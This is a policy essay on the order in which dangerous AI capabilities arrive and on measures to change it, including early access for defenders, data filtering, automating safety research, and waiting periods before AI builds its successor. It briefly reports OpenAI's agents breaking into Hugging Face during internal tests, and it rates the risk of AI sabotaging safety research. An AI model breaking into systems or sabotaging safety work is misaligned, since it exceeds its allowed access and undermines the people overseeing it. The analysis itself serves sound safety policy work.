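Faster AI research shortens some delays more than others. If 18 months of the 24-month gap depend on AI progress and the other 6 on laboratory work that can't be sped up, quadrupling the pace of AI progress reduces the gap to 10.5 months, rather than the 6 it would be if the whole gap depended on AI progress. Faster research should therefore bring digital capabilities forward more than biological ones.

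Automated AI research could reverse the order in which dangerous capabilities arrive. Suppose a biological capability needs only 12 months of laboratory work, and a form of persuasion needs 18 months of AI progress at the present pace. The biological capability would come first. But if automated research made AI progress four times faster, the persuasion capability would arrive after four and a half months, while the biological one would still take 12. Predicting the order from current trends therefore requires considering what causes each delay.

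The gap between leaders and followers can grow even as the gaps between capabilities shrink. An open-weight model six months behind the best closed model lacks six months of progress at the present pace. If the leader's pace quadruples and the open model is still six months behind, it lacks the equivalent of two years of progress at the present pace. Alexander therefore doubts that open models would do much to check the leading companies during an intelligence explosion. The delay would give defenders some protection from ordinary criminals, but it would also leave much more power with whoever controlled the leading model.

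### Does automated research make the order irrelevant?

If automated research soon leads to every other capability, the order in which they arrive may seem unimportant. A government with only a year before superintelligence arrives might do better to concentrate on controlling that system than on preparing separately for hackers, viruses and propaganda. A safe system can help with those other problems, and if the system is unsafe, they may no longer matter much.

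Forethought considers two beliefs that could support this view. One is that AI will change the world little before AGI, because progress will be too fast for earlier systems to spread. The other is that people who prepare for a silent explosion can do an unusually large amount of good, because few others are preparing. Forethought finds neither very convincing. Current AI systems already seem close to being able to change a great deal, large jumps in technology are rare, and it isn't clear that anyone is well placed to help once a silent explosion has begun.

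Events since December 2025 have strengthened Forethought's first reply, because AI hacking has changed what governments do before anyone has AGI. These events have done less to settle the second question, because research has accelerated at the same time. Forethought itself doesn't think focusing on the silent path is clearly wrong.

Even if automated research produced every other capability within a year, the changes before it would still affect how that year went. An earlier economic boom or a successful propaganda campaign could bring different people to power. Earlier changes would also determine whether the leading company had secured its model weights, and so whether one group or several controlled the AI systems doing the research. They would determine which tools people had when they needed them, such as reliable AI forecasts, a trained team of government testers or a stockpile of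 protective masks. The stockpile would matter because a superintelligent system could design a better mask in seconds but would need more than a day to supply every hospital.

The order matters most for capabilities that arrive before AI research accelerates sharply, while people still have months or years to act. Forethought points out that people today also have a comparative advantage in working on these early changes. People in the future can work on later problems with help from better AI, but they can't secure a model that someone has already stolen. The order matters least among capabilities that arrive within a few weeks of one another, because hardly anyone could respond to one before the next arrived.

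## Can the order be changed?

People can probably change the order somewhat, but not by holding back one AI skill while closely related skills improve. Companies can let defenders use a new model first, keep dangerous knowledge out of some models, use more AI for safety research, and wait before using a new model to build the next one. These steps are harder because related skills tend to improve together, and because one company's restraint may achieve little if its competitors are only months behind.

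### Differential technology development

*Differential technology development* (2022), by Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, builds on an idea of Nick Bostrom's to argue that governments and funders can reduce risk by changing the order in which technologies arrive, delaying those that increase risk and speeding up those that reduce it.

Some technologies reduce risk by making a dangerous one safer. A filter on a coal plant's chimney does this, and a filter on a chatbot's answers might too. Others protect people from the harm, as a sea wall does and faster software repair might. A third kind replaces the dangerous technology with a safer one, as solar panels do for coal and a narrow medical model might do for a general one.

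Changing the order requires foreseeing what a technology will do and being able to change its timing. Sandbrink and colleagues found that both are sometimes possible, and that the approach may help even after a harmful technology has spread widely. Foresight includes knowing what depends on what, such as whether design or manufacturing is the slow step in making a vaccine.

Changing the order also requires improving some AI skills without improving others. A government can pay for solar panels without paying for coal plants, but a company that trains a model to write better code will probably make it better at hacking too.

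Steering investment is easier in AI than in many industries because a handful of companies train the strongest models. Forethought thinks the order of AI's effects on the world may be quite easy to change. It considers a silent intelligence explosion unusually dangerous and suggests investing early in other uses of AI, such as tools that help people coordinate, so that the world is better equipped before AI research accelerates.

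### Giving defenders a head start

Anthropic had already built Mythos Preview when it announced Project Glasswing, so the project delayed most people's access to the capability but not its development. For hacking, delaying access is usually more useful than delaying development. If Anthropic had built the model six months later, attackers would have had to wait, but so would the defenders who needed it to find flaws.

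The software firms with early access found many more flaws, though there is no proof that they suffered fewer attacks. The main weakness of early access is that the head start may be too short. Suppose defenders need two months to find the most serious flaws and three more to get customers to install the repairs. A six-month head start would give them enough time for both steps, but a one-month head start would end before they had finished finding the flaws.

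In early June, EM360Tech (2026) reported a prediction that other companies could have models like Mythos within six to twelve months. OpenAI already had a model with similar test scores, and an open-weight model matched a newer Mythos model by November.

Governments may want access to new models before defenders get it. On 2 June President Trump ordered officials to design a voluntary scheme under which developers could give the government a new model to test up to 30 days before releasing it to their trusted partners. But if competitors are about to catch up anyway, each day of government testing leaves one day less for the firms that repair software.

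Delaying public access also doesn't prevent dangers from a company's internal use of a model. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during internal tests, and a company can use an unreleased model to automate its own research. To slow that research, the company has to restrict what its own staff do with the model.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

A developer can filter dangerous material, such as methods for making pathogens more harmful, out of the text a model learns from. It can also try to make a finished model forget such material, a process called unlearning. Both methods aim to leave the model without the knowledge, so that a user cannot coax it out, as can happen with a model that is only trained to refuse.

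Resistance to retraining matters most for open-weight models, since anyone can retrain them. Filtering the training data is currently the safeguard hardest to remove after release. Unlearning is less dependable because further training may restore what the model lost. Both methods can delay the capability itself, which early access for defenders cannot do, but only in models whose developers use them.

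It is unclear how much filtering would reduce practical help to an attacker. Active Site's laboratory trial didn't include a filtered model. A filtered model could also look up what it had never learned. GPT-6.2 Astra rebuilt biological software from published papers, which suggests that a strong model can make good use of such information.

Filtering suits biology better than hacking. Few users need detailed knowledge of dangerous viruses, so a general chatbot can do without it. Scientists who develop vaccines do need it, but a company could give them a separate, unfiltered model after checking who they are. Hacking depends on understanding code and finding mistakes in it, and a model without those skills would be a poor programmer.

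### Will AI speed up safety research in time?

If AI automates research on making models safe before it automates research on making them more capable, safeguards could be ready when companies need them. But Jan Wehner predicted in an online forum post that AI will speed up most capabilities research tenfold before it does the same for most safety research.

The order could matter a great deal. If capabilities research became ten times faster two years before safety research did, it would make 20 years' worth of progress at the old pace while safety research made two.

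Wehner compared five areas of safety research, including interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), with five areas of capabilities research, such as pretraining and making models cheaper to run. He rated each area from 1 to 10 on seven factors, where a higher rating means AI is likely to speed up that area sooner. The table gives the average ratings for the two groups.

| Factor | Weight | Safety | Capabilities |
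|---|---|---|---|
| Clear feedback | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 |
| Limited by labour more than computing power | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| More engineering than insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| Companies' incentive to automate | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 |
| Low risk of sabotage by the AI | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 |
| Available data | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 |
| Weighted average | | 5.21 | 6.45 |

The biggest advantage capabilities research has is better feedback, because safety is much harder to measure. Safety research has an advantage almost as large, because it needs less computing power and so gains more from extra AI labour. These two advantages nearly cancel out, so the result depends on how much each field relies on engineering and on several smaller factors.

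The result is fairly robust to the choice of weights. Safety research would come out ahead on average only if the weight on computing power more than doubled, to about 5.4. The ratings are much less reliable, because Wehner spent about a week on the project and combined his own judgements with ratings from three chatbots.

The averages also hide some overlap. Testing for dangerous capabilities scored 5.93, while improving pretraining methods scored only 5.37 because it needs so much computing power.

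People who replied to the post raised several objections:

- **AI systems may not sabotage safety research.** One reader thought Wehner should consider separately the case in which they do and the case in which they don't. Wehner agreed that this would be better, but said his conclusion would stand even without this factor.
- **Feedback on capabilities will get slower.** If a model can do most week-long tasks, testing an improved version on such tasks may take weeks. Many safety experiments can still use short tasks. The same reader accepted that pretraining and efficiency would keep their quick measures of success.
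- **Capabilities research may need more creativity than Wehner assumed.** Another reader pointed to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which opened up a new way of building AI. Wehner accepted that his forecast would be less relevant if progress came from a new approach.
- **Some safety work needs quantity more than quality.** Thousands of crude examples of AI sabotage could help researchers train a system to detect it, even if none would fool an expert.

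The objection about slower feedback is the most serious, because slower feedback would shrink the largest advantage of capabilities research. But the objection concerns models much better than today's, and companies may already have greatly accelerated capabilities research by then.

Wehner's analysis also suggests where to invest. Researchers could turn vague safety questions into problems with measurable answers, for example by building models with known faults and checking whether a method finds them. They could also write detailed project plans now, so that AI needs less insight to carry them out. The main weakness of this approach is that many of the resulting tools would speed up capabilities research too.

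Companies can also move staff to safety work. Anthropic has transferred dozens of technical staff from capabilities work to safety and security and is moving more than 100 others, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). To find out whether such investment works, Chan and colleagues recommend that companies test AI on both safety and capabilities research and ask staff in both areas how much it helps them.

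### Waiting before AI builds its successor

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed a "speed limit" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would legally require a company to wait before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, say the suggested wait is 60 to 90 days. Amodei opposes a general pause because he thinks it is infeasible, would mean giving up large benefits and could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

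Suppose developing a new model's successor would take researchers 180 days with the old model's help, and the new model would make them twice as fast. If they can use the new model immediately, they finish in 90 days. If they have to wait 60 days to use it, they do a third of the work at the old pace and the rest in another 60 days, so they finish after 120. The wait delays them by 30 days. But if the new model makes them ten times as fast, they finish in 18 days without the wait and 72 days with it, a delay of 54 days.

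A fixed wait therefore has a modest effect while AI helps only a little, and a much larger one once AI could produce a new generation every few weeks. With a 60-day wait, a company could go through at most about six generations a year. The company might evade the rule by making many small improvements, none of which counted as "significantly more capable", so regulators would need a reliable way to measure progress.

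Anthropic has adopted a much shorter wait of 14 days. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to competition and pressure from investors. In the example with a twofold speed-up, 14 days would delay the next model by only a week. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that safety and security staff may use the new model during the wait, so a waiting period can also help safety work catch up. Wehner had suggested a similar rule, with a month for safety research.

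Anthropic also delayed the capabilities of its next model by postponing pretraining at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's security and alignment. The company has separately paused general releases of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse, but this delays only public access.

OpenAI's experience shows how hard it is to slow research by restricting one model. On 7 August, soon after the training pause that followed the Hugging Face break-in, the company added restrictions on GPT-6 Astra because of the model's hacking skills. Over the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but OpenAI found that about 85% of the freed computing power went to other models. These figures imply that the total fell by only about 2%, although the restrictions did slow work on the most dangerous model.

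David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning large companies would use regulation to protect themselves from competitors. He argued that large labs could absorb the fixed costs, but the many businesses that build small custom models could not. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) had already questioned whether the industry should regulate itself, since Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public.

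The charge is partly fair for compulsory tests and audits, which would cost a small developer a larger share of its income. But Parekh reports that the rules would cover only companies at or near the frontier, so most custom models would be exempt. The charge is weaker against the waiting period, which would do the most to slow the company whose new model would speed up its research the most, and that may well be Anthropic. Anthropic still has a commercial interest in the rules, which is a good reason to let someone else write them.

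### What if AI skills rise together?

Models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others, so it may be impossible to hold back one dangerous skill for long. This is a serious problem for plans to remove hacking skill from a model that can program, or to build research tools that speed up only safety work. It is less serious for biology, where developers can remove specialised facts without removing the ability to reason.

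The objection hardly affects early access for defenders, which changes who has a skill first without changing the skill itself. For skills that serve both attack and defence, Chan and colleagues see a key question in whether people can put the defensive uses in place before the harmful ones spread.

Slowing AI research could be useful even if every AI skill improved at the same rate, because vaccine factories, stockpiles of masks and new laws depend mostly on human work. Suppose a dangerous biological capability is 12 months away at the present pace of AI progress, and a stockpile takes 18 months to build. The capability then arrives before the stockpile is ready. If AI progress slows to half its present pace, the capability takes 24 months and the stockpile is ready six months before it, even though the order of the AI skills stays the same.

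### What if competitors don't follow?

A waiting period is the measure most vulnerable to competition. Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", so six weeks is a substantial delay. If a company with a three-month lead lost 30 days on each generation and its competitors lost none, its lead would be gone after three generations.

Early access fails when a competitor releases an equally capable model to everyone, and one unfiltered open-weight model can undo much of the benefit of filtering. Safety research is least affected by competitors, because a company can publish its methods and competitors can easily use them if they choose to.

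Amodei argues that good practices spread. When job candidates choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to explain this to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that this happens but objects that Anthropic's progress also encourages others to race towards superintelligence.

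Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician who writes about algorithms, told Scientific American in response to an earlier Anthropic proposal that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown and that Elon Musk would never agree to one. Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the direction of Amodei's first essay in September, and the leading labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House later that month. But in early December, VandeHei and Allen pointed out that there were still no new laws and no real enforcement.

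A law could bind every American company, but not Chinese ones. Parekh cites Amodei's view that American labs are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that this lead leaves time for reasonable precautions, especially if the United States tightens its controls on chip exports. But a few delays of 60 to 90 days could use up a six-month lead if Chinese developers did not wait too.

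Any agreement would also need a way to catch cheating, because a company can break a waiting period by using a model internally without releasing it. Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside the labs with nearly the same access as employees, so they could check which models researchers were using. The United States has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but it could not be used to check whether a lab had started using its newest model too soon.
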